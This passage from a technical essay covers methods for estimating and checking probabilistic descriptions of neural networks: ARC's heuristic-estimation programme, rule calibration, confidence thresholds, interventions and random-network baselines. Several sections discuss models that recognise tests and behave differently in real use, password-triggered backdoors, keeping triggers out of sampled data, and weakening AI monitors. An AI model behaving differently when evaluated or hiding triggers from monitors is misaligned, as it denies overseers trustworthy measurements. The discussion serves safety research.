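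In full, ARC conjectures that every model architecture has an estimator G with the following property. For every setting θ of the model's parameters, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every error tolerance ε:

1. G takes at most a constant factor longer than running the model 1/ε² times.
2. On average over random contexts, G is at least as accurate as that many random runs would be:

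E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² × E_c[ Var_x(M(c, x)) ]

3. G is "mechanistic".

The contexts prevent the explanation from just storing the answer, which it could do if there were only one average to estimate. There are too many possible contexts to store an answer for each, so the explanation has to describe something that generates the answers. For the toy model, "approve if the sum is at least 1" is enough to work out the approval probability for any first score.

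The principle only requires the estimator to match random sampling, because some behaviour has no useful structure. Suppose a function's output depends on just 10 of its 100 input bits, and its outputs for the 1,024 possible patterns of those bits look like coin flips. Even if an explanation identifies the bits that matter, the estimator still has to check the patterns. If it has time for only 512, it should count the 1s among their outputs and assume that half of the remaining outputs are 1. Its estimate of the fraction of 1s would then have a typical error of about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples. This improvement is much smaller than the gain from understanding a function with more structure.

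An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. A second version of the principle is therefore that an algorithm can build the explanation while the model trains, in about the same time as the training takes. This could roughly double the computation needed for training.

ARC has some evidence for the principle in simple cases where no explanation is needed. In addition to its results on random MLPs, it reports methods that compete with sampling on two other problems. The first is estimating the probability that a random point lies on the positive side of every one of several random planes, and the second is estimating the probability that random inputs satisfy a random logical formula.

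### Why "mechanistic" has no definition

Without the third condition, the principle would be trivially true, because ordinary sampling already meets the first two. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but ARC's Michael Winer gives a working rule, which is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. The rule applies to the whole model, to every component and to anything else one might build from them.

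A mechanistic estimator can use random samples, so checking whether a method uses them can misclassify it. Winer's example concerns a function that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose we want its average over all numbers up to 2³⁰, and its values at 1,000 random points add up to 40. Sampling extrapolates from these points and gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator uses the same points but assumes that the remaining values average zero, so it returns 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

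Conversely, testing the evenly spread inputs in the challenge involves no random choice. But the method still assumes that the network behaves similarly on untested inputs, so it doesn't seem to be mechanistic under Winer's rule.

Without a definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle in general. Researchers can still test individual cases when they agree on whether an algorithm qualifies, as they do for cumulant propagation.

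### Trained networks

Training can create structure that cumulant propagation discards. ARC expects some specific high-order cumulants to matter much more than others in a trained network. The estimator would then need "advice", a form of explanation that identifies which cumulants to track and changes with each training step. ARC compares its results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating the advice to the inductive step, which is still missing.

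No complete solution exists yet, even for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. ARC reported in 2025 that it could supply the necessary advice for this case but was still working on an efficient way to turn that advice into an estimate.

Language models have billions of parameters, but even trained models with a few hundred are hard to understand. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of transformers and recurrent networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that learned simple algorithmic tasks. When ARC released the collection, the largest model it believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into understanding a model with 432 parameters and failed.

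This comparison may be too pessimistic, because ARC doesn't intend for people to read the explanations. They could be as long and incomprehensible as the model, provided an estimator can use them. But progress is harder to judge when people can't understand the explanations, since the only test is whether the resulting estimates are accurate.

Analysing finished weights may also not always work, for a theoretical reason. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe one can rewrite any program so that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights hid its algorithm in this way, a method that used only the weights would fail. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it appears. Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and calls continued failure on simple examples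 "a huge red flag".

### Facts that have no explanation

The plan also has to deal with facts that a model has memorised. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training text. The reasons they appeared together lie in political history, so analysing the weights will not reveal them. An explanation therefore has to accept some regularities without explaining them.

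It is hard to decide which statements need explaining. If "Obama follows Barack" needs no explanation, someone could say the same of "the model behaves well when asked to". But the second statement does need checking, because a model might behave well only to pass its tests. Trying to explain everything, however, could waste effort. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity accounts for both, and rediscovering physics wouldn't help anyone predict the model's behaviour.

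One reply separates facts about the data from facts about the computation. How often one word follows another in human writing is a fact about the data. A network's behaviour on a given input follows from its weights, so in principle it always has an explanation. Wu and colleagues extend this idea in their version of the conjecture, which implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without making them play.

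The reply also needs a way to keep complicated claims out of the list of accepted facts, and a preference for simple facts might do this. "Obama follows Barack" is simple to state, while "the data are such that this model always behaves well" depends on the whole model and is about as complicated as the model.

This draws a clearer line and removes the need to decide separately which parts of the computation deserve an explanation. But it makes the conjecture more ambitious, because any regularity in a network's computation that sampling can detect must now have an explanation that an estimator can use. Nobody has shown this for a trained model of practical interest.

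### Real inputs

The theorem about random networks assumes that the input distribution D has a known formula, but for a deployed chatbot, D has to come from data. Winer argues that sampling is acceptable here. Training has shaped the model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the natural world that way. We can therefore learn D from examples and still analyse the model mechanistically.

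Estimating from structure can also make better use of the data than counting failures. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, and the model fails when the input exceeds 3. The failure probability is 0.00135. With 1,000 examples, counting failures gives a typical error of about 86% of that value. Using the same examples to estimate the mean, and then calculating the failure probability from the bell curve formula, reduces the typical error to about 10%. But this gain comes from knowing the shape of the input distribution D. If extreme inputs are more common than a bell curve predicts, the second method will underestimate the failure probability, and collecting more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

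Winer's argument is weaker when other models produce the inputs. Users paste in text from chatbots, search tools return pages that models wrote, and agents send one another messages. Training has shaped these inputs too, so they no longer come from an unoptimised source. Sampling can still measure how common such inputs are now, but a model that could influence another model's inputs might keep a trigger out of the sampled data and use it later.

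An accurate estimate can also be misleading if D is the wrong distribution. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular password of 100 random digits. If prompts drawn from D contain the password only by chance, the probability of misbehaviour might be around 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and an estimator that returned this number would be right. Anyone who knew the password could still trigger the behaviour every time. A description would need a separate rule for prompts that contain the password to reveal the danger. That rule would have a precision of 1 and negligible coverage.

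## Testing whether the stated probabilities hold

A confidence interval for a rule's precision assumes that the choice of rule didn't depend on the test inputs, and that later inputs will come from the same distribution. Often neither is true, because a search picks the rule for doing well on those inputs, and people then apply the stated precision to whatever inputs arrive. A stated probability can therefore be wrong even when every calculation behind it is correct.

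### Rules that look good by luck

Suppose a search tries 1,000 rules, each with a true precision of 0.5, and checks each rule on 20 inputs. Each rule has a 0.59% chance of holding on at least 16 of the 20, so about six of the 1,000 will appear to be at least 80% precise. The best one will most likely hold on 17. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 17 out of 20 runs from 0.62 to 0.97, which excludes the true precision of 0.5.

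The interval formula works as intended. Its intervals miss the true precision for about 41 of the 1,000 rules, which is within the permitted 5%. But a search that keeps the best-looking rules picks them from those 41. Obregon links the inflated probabilities of extracted rules to this effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

One remedy is to test the six finalists on fresh data. Each will hold on about half of 20 new inputs, and the chance that any of the six again holds on at least 16 is 3.5%. A rule with a true precision of 0.9 would hold on at least 16 with probability 96%.

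Another remedy is to require stronger evidence for every rule. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false success below 5% across 1,000 rules, each rule may have only a 0.005% chance of passing by luck, so it must hold on at least 19 of 20 inputs. A rule with a true precision of 0.9 passes that test only 39% of the time. With 40 inputs per rule, the threshold is 33, and the same rule passes 96% of the time. It would pass two rounds of 20 inputs, with a threshold of 16 in each, 92% of the time.

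So the correction doesn't waste data, but it requires a count of the rules tried. That count is hard to determine for a greedy search, which builds each round of candidates from the best rules of the previous round. Testing the final rules on fresh data avoids the problem, because only those rules need to be counted.

### Separate data for discovery and confirmation

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, apply this idea to agent workflows, the procedures that set when an agent plans, uses tools or checks its work. Developers often pick the workflow with the best benchmark score and then search for types of task where its advantage disappears. If both choices use the same results, both can reflect luck. The proposed method works as follows:

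1. Split the tasks into a discovery set and a confirmation set, keeping all runs of the same task together.
2. On the discovery set, pick the best workflow and search for a rule that weakens its advantage by giving some tasks more weight. The rule can use only features known before the agent starts, such as the length of the goal or the tools required.
3. Freeze the rule and repeat the comparison on the confirmation set, with error limits that cover all the planned claims together.
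4. Make no claim if the rule depends on too few tasks, or if small changes to the discovery data produce a different rule.

In simulations, 95% intervals for the worst-performing third of the tasks contained the true value 91.6% of the time when the researchers used the same data to pick the third and measure it, and 93.6% of the time when they used separate data. The difference is small, probably because picking the lowest of only three estimates adds little bias. If three groups are equally good and their estimates are independent, a 95% interval for the one with the lowest estimate contains the true value about 93% of the time. With 1,000 such groups, it would almost never contain it.

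Splitting the data doesn't help if too few tasks remain. With 40 tasks, standard intervals based on a bell curve covered all ten claims at once only 90.6–93.5% of the time, while wider intervals with a Bonferroni correction did so 96.4–97.6% of the time.

The researchers then ran three workflows twice on each of 80 tasks from τ-bench. On the 40 discovery tasks, adding a planner and a verifier to the agent Qwen3-8B raised its success rate by 3.75 percentage points, or three extra successes in 80 runs. The gain on the confirmation tasks was zero. Tests with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, also showed no confirmed benefit, and neither model's results gave a stable rule about where a workflow does badly.

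The verifier may still be useful, because 40 tasks could easily miss a real effect. Even with 200 tasks and a weakness planted on purpose, the method found and confirmed the weakness in only 64.6% of trials. Xu and colleagues are right to report such claims as "not confirmed" rather than as evidence that the workflows are equally good.

### Calibration within each rule

A rule can be useful on fresh data even if its stated probability is wrong. Suppose a description of the toy approval model states an approval probability of 0.8 both for applicants with x₁ of at least 0.8 and for those with x₁ between 0.6 and 0.8, but the true rates are 0.9 and 0.7. The two groups are equally large, so the model approves exactly 80% of them overall, and the description looks perfectly calibrated.

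The usual summary measure, expected calibration error (ECE), can miss errors in individual rules. It groups predictions by their stated probability and compares each group's average with the observed frequency. If two rules both state 0.8, but one holds more often than that and the other less often, they end up in the same group and their errors can cancel. To find these errors, one has to test each rule separately, by taking its stated probability and subtracting the share of held-out inputs on which it holds.

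Obregon measured this gap for RuleCOSI+, which extracts rules from large collections of decision trees and labels each rule with its precision on the training data. More than 70% of the rules had a stated probability of exactly 1. Among rules that applied to fewer than ten held-out cases, the stated probability was too high by about 20 percentage points on average. In a small medical dataset, one rule predicted that freezing would cure a wart if the patient was 50 or younger and received treatment within about eight months. It held for all 33 matching patients in the training data, but only six of the seven in the held-out data.

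One failure is enough to refute a probability of 1, but seven patients are too few to show much else. The 95% interval for six out of seven runs from 42% to 99.6%. Testing every rule therefore requires enough held-out inputs for each one, which is hardest for rules with low coverage. These gaps also include the original trees' mistakes, because the rules were compared with the patients' actual outcomes rather than with the trees' outputs.

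RCProb, Obregon's replacement for RuleCOSI+, pulls rules with little data towards the probability q that the original trees give. For a rule that held on k of n training cases, with n at least 5, this estimate is

(k + 5q) / (n + 5)

If a rule held on five of five cases and q is 0.8, the estimate is 0.9. RCProb then mixes this with a naive Bayes estimate, which treats the rule's conditions as independent evidence. For the wart rule, the result was 0.956. The naive Bayes estimate gets a weight of n/(n + 50), which seems backwards for rules with plenty of data. With 950 training cases, the observed frequency is accurate to within a few points, yet 95% of the weight goes to an estimate that assumes independence.

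For rules with fewer than ten held-out cases, RCProb reduced the average gap from about 20 points to 13. Its main result is a median reduction in log loss of 71.9% for one type of tree collection and 62.5% for another. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so a rule that assigns probability 1 to an outcome that doesn't occur would have an infinite loss. Obregon caps the loss at 34.5 per case, and a different cap would have given different percentages. The Brier score, which uses squared errors and needs no cap, hardly changed. RCProb therefore seems to help mainly by removing false certainty.

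One can also correct the probabilities after extracting the rules. Temperature scaling uses held-out data to fit a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. On six datasets with the first type of tree collection, it lowered RuleCOSI+'s average log loss from 1.14 to 0.29, compared with 0.25 for RCProb without it. But the ECE computed separately for each class rose from 0.037 to 0.052. A single adjustment for all predictions can't fix errors that go in opposite directions.

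A method can be well calibrated and still often disagree with the model it describes. Of the rule extraction methods compared, DefragTrees had the lowest ECE because it rarely gave high probabilities. Its stated probabilities averaged 0.72, matching its accuracy. But it agreed with the original trees on only about three-quarters of cases, while RCProb agreed on about 91%.

### Fidelity estimates from Venn-Abers prediction

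Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) calibrate a description against the model's own outputs in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*. They train a decision tree to imitate a neural network, and each leaf predicts the network's output for the inputs that reach it. A leaf's raw fidelity is the share of its training inputs for which its prediction matches the network's output. A leaf can have as few as five training inputs, so a raw fidelity of 1 may be weak evidence that the leaf will match the network on new inputs.

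They correct these figures with Venn-Abers prediction, which uses a separate calibration set. For each new input, the method works as follows:

1. Add the input to the calibration set with the label "no", as if the network had answered "no".
2. Fit a step function that converts the tree's raw score into a frequency of "yes" and never decreases as the score rises. Read off the probability for the new input, p₀.
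3. Repeat both steps with the label "yes" to get a second probability, p₁.

The method's calibration guarantee depends on the fact that one of the two labels must be the network's real answer. The probabilities p₀ and p₁ form an interval, and p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁) combines them into a single number when one is needed.

A leaf that the step function keeps separate from the others might have four calibration inputs, all of which get a "yes" from the network. Adding a "no" gives 4/5 and adding a "yes" gives 5/5, so the interval is 0.8 to 1 and the single number is 0.83. With 99 such inputs, the interval would be 0.99 to 1. The interval is wider when the leaf has less data, but it isn't a confidence interval for the leaf's fidelity. For 18 "yes" answers out of 19, the Venn-Abers interval is 0.90 to 0.95, while the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.74 to 0.999.

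Johansson and colleagues found that the resulting fidelity estimates were well calibrated on 25 two-class datasets. They also applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks an enzyme involved in metabolism. Some leaves of the extracted tree had high fidelity and narrow intervals, while others had wide intervals. A chemist could therefore use the tree's explanation for some molecules and ignore it for others, which a single fidelity figure for the whole tree wouldn't allow.

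The guarantee doesn't cover each leaf separately, however. Suppose leaf A has a raw score of 1 and leaf B has 0.9, but on the calibration data the network says "yes" to 60% of the inputs in A and 85% of those in B. The step function can't go down as the score rises, so it gives both leaves the same probability. If the leaves are equally large, that probability is about 0.73, which is too high for A and too low for B. Treating every leaf as its own category would prevent this, but the intervals would be wider because each would depend on less data.

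The experiments set aside a third of the training data for calibration. Someone describing a finished model does not need to do this, because they can get labels by running the model on any new inputs.

### Thresholds tuned on the calibration data

Software often acts on a model's answer only if the model's stated confidence is high enough. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studies this practice for typed decision models, which read a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. A company might accept every answer whose confidence is above a threshold, send the rest to a person, and promise that 95% of the accepted answers are right. This amounts to a rule with a precision of 0.95, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

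Choosing the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers in a calibration set are right automates the most decisions, but it favours thresholds that happened to do well in that sample. Brom ran 190 evaluations, each with thousands of redrawn calibration samples. With this choice, the guarantee failed in 147 of them, while an existing procedure called Learn then Test met it in all 190.

Learn then Test starts with a strict threshold and lowers it one step at a time. At each step it computes a lower confidence limit on the accuracy of the accepted answers, and it stops when the limit falls below the target. It can end at a threshold whose true accuracy is below the target only if the first such threshold it tries passes by chance. With 95% limits, that happens at most 5% of the time, so the method doesn't need to correct for the number of thresholds tried.

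This protection requires more data. If 57 of 60 accepted answers are right, the observed accuracy is 95%, but the lower limit is about 88%. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 59 accepted answers to pass.

Brom also tested a rule that starts at the lowest threshold, moves up and takes the first one that passes a similar limit. It accepted more answers than Learn then Test in 128 of the 190 evaluations and never accepted fewer. But it lacks Learn then Test's guarantee, because each inadequate threshold it tries on the way up could pass by luck. Whether accepting more answers is worth that risk depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

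Calibration data need to be representative whatever threshold is chosen. When Brom used items from outside the original dataset, the methods with lower limits, including Learn then Test, failed to meet their guarantee in two of six cases.

### When the inputs change

In the toy model, restricting x₂ to values up to 0.5 lowered the precision of "x₁ is at least 0.8" to 0.8 but didn't affect the rule without exceptions. A rule is guaranteed to hold after such a change only if it has been proved for every input in its region. Having no exceptions in a test isn't enough, because the new population may contain many inputs of a kind the test missed.

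Large changes in precision also occur in practice. Brom calibrated a threshold on English requests to Jev, a commercial typed decision model, and applied it to the same kind of request in 51 other locales (combinations of language and region). The 95% precision guarantee held in only eight of them. A guarantee calibrated on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing errors.

Reweighting can update a precision without new tests if we know how the input probabilities have changed. As in importance sampling, each old test input is weighted by its new probability divided by its old one. In the toy example, applicants with x₂ up to 0.5 get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0. The model approved about 80% of the old test applicants with x₁ of at least 0.8 and x₂ up to 0.5, so the reweighted precision is correct, though it uses only half of the tests.

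Reweighting fails if the old tests leave out some of the new inputs. Suppose the change goes the other way, from tests with x₂ up to 0.5 to a population with x₂ up to 1. Reweighting can't show what the model does when x₂ is above 0.5. The old tests cover half of the new applicants with x₁ of at least 0.8, and the model approves 80% of that half. The precision could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. Xu and colleagues give the same warning about their method, which can reweight the types of task in the benchmark but can't cover missing ones.

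A few tests with very large weights can also dominate the result. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tests concern medical questions, which will make up half of the new traffic. Each medical test then gets a weight of 50 and every other test about 0.5. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here is about 40. The 1,000 tests give roughly the accuracy of 40 equally weighted tests.

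The weights must also take into account the feature that changed. If the test records contained only x₁, its distribution would look the same before and after the change, so every weight would be 1 and the reweighted precision would stay at 0.9 although the true figure had fallen to 0.8. When nobody knows what will change, it is safer to keep testing. In Brom's experiments with changing inputs, when the change made the model less accurate, the stated probability held more often if the threshold was chosen again in every time window.

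### Models that recognise tests

A model may detect that a test differs from real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. In the tests, an agent works on a long task and comes across something such as a warning or a restriction. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they detect signs of a test.

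The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether agents respect warnings, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

An agent's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised the test as one. Agents succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. In the latter case, they may have treated the warning itself as a malicious instruction. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents only that they were being evaluated, the success rate did not change significantly. Telling them the right or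 the wrong aim changed it substantially, in opposite directions.

A description that took its probabilities from this test would understate how often these models respect warnings in real use, although the real cases matched the tests only approximately and six models is a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats overestimates and underestimates of misbehaviour as equally possible in general. It adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test may be more reliable for ranking models than for stating a probability.

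One could add the predicate "the reasoning mentions a test" to the description and measure precision separately with and without it. But this would miss a model that recognises a test and doesn't mention it in its reasoning. If a model recognised every test, reweighting would fail completely, because the model would never mistake a test input for a real one.

The alternative is to measure behaviour in real use, which requires a way to spot failures. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release tests of models. If an agent respects warnings 90% of the time and the monitor misses half of the failures, the measured rate will be 95%. If the monitor then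 gets worse, the measured rate will rise even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

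## Testing whether the description explains the behaviour

A description can state the right frequencies without identifying what produces them. The toy approval model approves when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. Suppose a second model approves when x₁ is at least x₂. For any given x₁, both approve with probability x₁, so a description that uses only x₁ gives the same probabilities for both. But a higher x₂ helps an applicant under the toy model and hurts under the second. If x₂ ranges only from 0 to 0.5, the approval rate for applicants with x₁ of at least 0.8 falls from 90% to 80% in the toy model and rises from 90% to 100% in the second.

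Besides checking frequencies, one can test whether a description's estimates are consistent with each other, how much behaviour it accounts for relative to its length, whether its predictions hold when someone alters the model, and whether it gives the right answers where these can be computed exactly.

### Coherent estimates

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate that a heuristic estimator, which makes a best guess from arguments, gives for a quantity Y after considering a set of arguments Π. One natural requirement is linearity:

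G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π)

If the coverages are known, a linear estimator combines its estimates for separate regions just as the law of total probability does.

Another requirement is respect for proofs, which means that an estimate should stay within a proved bound when the estimator is given an argument based on the proof. If someone proves that Y ≥ 0, there should be an argument π based on the proof such that G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π includes π.

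*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101 to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 = 10.049875… is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

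At the start, the estimator should expect its later estimates to average 90. If it had reason to expect a lower figure, it should have given that figure already. This is the iterated estimation property. For any set of arguments Π′ contained in a larger set Π,

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

Error orthogonality extends this to patterns in the errors. For any Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0

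Here X can be any other quantity. Suppose an estimator learned the digit of √101 but left its estimate of the sum at 90. The sum would tend to be above 90 when that digit was high and below 90 when it was low. The property rules out this kind of error, which the estimator would already have the information to correct.

Both properties concern an estimator's guesses about its own output, so an algorithm might satisfy them by recognising when it is asked for such a guess and returning the required answer. Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the first estimate of 90 was coherent but 12 too high.

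### Accuracy over many problems

One can avoid the self-reference by measuring errors over a distribution of problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[ (Y − f(Y)) × X ] = 0

where E is the average over problems Y drawn from the distribution. With X = 1, this requires the errors to average zero. In general, it means that adding a multiple of X to f can't reduce its mean squared error. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal numbers. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, so it isn't accurate with respect to c₁.

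Ideally, an estimator would be accurate with respect to every estimate its arguments supply, but this can be infeasible even for a simple problem. For example, the average product of n jointly normal variables with mean zero is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. The number of terms grows from three for four variables to 654,729,075 for 20. An argument might add up a structured subset of the terms with little computation, but merging two such partial sums into an accurate weighted total requires knowing how many terms they share. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* proves that finding this number is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Random sampling gives good approximate weights in reasonable time, unless the partial sums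 are nearly redundant.

Accuracy can also conflict with respect for proofs. The permanent of a 2 by 2 matrix is the sum of the products along its two diagonals, and simple estimates of it use the row sums, the column sums or the total of all entries. Suppose the entries usually follow a standard normal distribution, and take the weighted combination of these estimates that is accurate with respect to all of them. For a matrix with 10 in one corner and 0.1 elsewhere, the permanent is 1.01, but the combination gives about −10.7, even though a matrix with positive entries must have a positive permanent. The researchers concluded that accuracy is probably the wrong way to make "unpredictable errors" precise, and left open what should replace it.

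### Surprise accounting

Coherence alone doesn't favour an informative description over an uninformative one. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a score that does:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly guessing a fair coin flip has a surprise of one bit. The surprise of an explanation is roughly the number of coincidences or free choices it contains.

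ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves take the same inputs and feed into a final gate.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
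| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as the result of a coin flip, which is one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so knowing that the final gate is OR reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. Specifying that the gate is OR rather than AND takes one bit.

The NOT gates follow a regular pattern across 15 pairs of corresponding connections in the two halves. This makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree and raises the estimated probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78. Finally, in all seven pairs of corresponding AND and OR gates, one half has AND where the other has OR. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, and "a statement or its negation" is always true. About one in 8 million circuits with randomly chosen gates would show all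 23 coincidences.

The total is close to what statisticians call description length, the number of bits needed to write down an explanation and then encode the data using it. ARC also compares it to the Bayesian information criterion, a close relative of the AIC used earlier to test Markov chains for memory. There is a similar trade-off between proof length and the tightness of a bound, but one can't add them because they have different units.

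The score also applies to probability-weighted descriptions. Recording the toy model's decisions on 1,000 random applicants takes 1,000 bits without a description. A description that gives an approval probability of 0.75 when x₁ is at least 0.5 and 0.25 otherwise reduces this to about 811 bits, so it is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 189 bits to state. For ten applicants, it would save only about two bits. Overconfident probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 would raise the total for 1,000 applicants to about 1,136 bits, more than using no description.

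Surprise accounting also determines when a lookup table counts as an explanation. A table of the circuit's outputs takes 256 bits, as many as having no explanation and far more than the 23-bit explanation. But if a network has memorised unrelated facts and nothing shorter accounts for its answers, the table is good enough. It is hard to know that nothing shorter exists. ARC knew that nothing shorter than 23 bits would explain the circuit because it had chosen the top half at random and negated it to make the bottom half. For a trained network, one would have to compare the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, and there is no standard way to measure that amount.

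### Changing the quantity that a description names

If a description attributes an output to an internal quantity, one can change that quantity and see whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose a network for the toy model has a neuron that is supposed to hold x₁ + x₂. One applicant has scores 0.9 and 0.5, which sum to 1.4, and another has 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to 0.5. Copying the neuron's value from the first applicant's run into the second's should change the second applicant's rejection to an approval. If the decision doesn't change, the network doesn't rely on that neuron as the description claims.

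Researchers call this an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of such swaps after which the network and the proposed algorithm give the same output. If every swap copies a value from an input back into the same input, nothing changes, and the measure reduces to ordinary input-output accuracy. Swaps between different inputs can reveal more. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network that performs its task perfectly but doesn't always respond to swaps as the proposed algorithm would.

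For a description with probabilities, the test is whether the probabilities move by the right amount. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model whether it would say various statements. Half of these fit a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and half didn't. They pushed the model towards the persona in two ways: by putting up to 128 example answers in the prompt, and by adding a "steering vector" to its activations. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of texts. In outline, their formula is

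log-odds of a persona-matching answer = b + a × m + c × N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, b, c and α are fitted constants. Suppose the log-odds start at −4, a probability of 1.8%. If steering adds 2, the probability rises to 12%, and the same is true if the examples add 2. Together they raise it to 50%.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas. The vector can't have worked just by making "yes" more likely, because "no" was the matching answer for half the statements. But correlation ignores errors of scale, so predictions that were always half the true value would still correlate perfectly. The researchers interpret the log-odds as the model's belief in a concept. Any mechanism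 that adds to the log-odds would produce the same curves, so the result supports the formula more strongly than this interpretation.

### Running the same test on a random network

A good score on an intervention test means little if the same procedure gives a good score on a network that has learned nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, checked for this with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable, which records the order of the names. To find this variable, the researchers trained a map that translates the model's activations into a form where the variable can be swapped.

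With a flexible enough map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on held-out examples, even for models with random weights. On a simpler task with a small network, it exceeded 80% with random weights. The random networks couldn't do the tasks at all, so they weren't using the algorithm. Activations usually retain enough information to reconstruct the whole input, so a powerful map can compute the right answer itself and set the activations to produce it. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two.

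Linear maps, by contrast, came close to 100% only once the largest model was fully trained, so their scores reflect something the model learned. However, nobody has shown that networks store everything linearly, so allowing only linear maps could miss a real mechanism. For each type of map, it seems better to report how much a trained network's score exceeds a random network's than to rely on a single score.

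*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.) Run the procedure on the trained network and on B randomised copies, and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a basic version of the test is cheap.

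The researchers applied this test to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies. Words like "awful" already indicate sentiment, and this information survives a pass through random layers. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies. Probes on layers that didn't beat the copies might still have predicted well, so those layers may contain the information even if training didn't put it there.

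### Checking explanations against exact answers

Language models can write fluent explanations of an agent's decisions, but a reader usually can't tell whether an explanation is right. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) therefore asked language models about small environments where a model checker can compute the true probabilities. One was a slippery grid on which a move may go sideways. Others involved trading shares, scheduling jobs and controlling a dam.

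The model checker Storm computed the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from every state, and how that probability changes with each possible action. The researchers then asked questions such as how likely success is from a given state, which action is best or worst, and whether any state in a list makes success impossible. One would use the answers to build an explanation like "the agent turned left because going right would probably end in a hole".

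| Answers from | Average score over seven environments |
|---|---|
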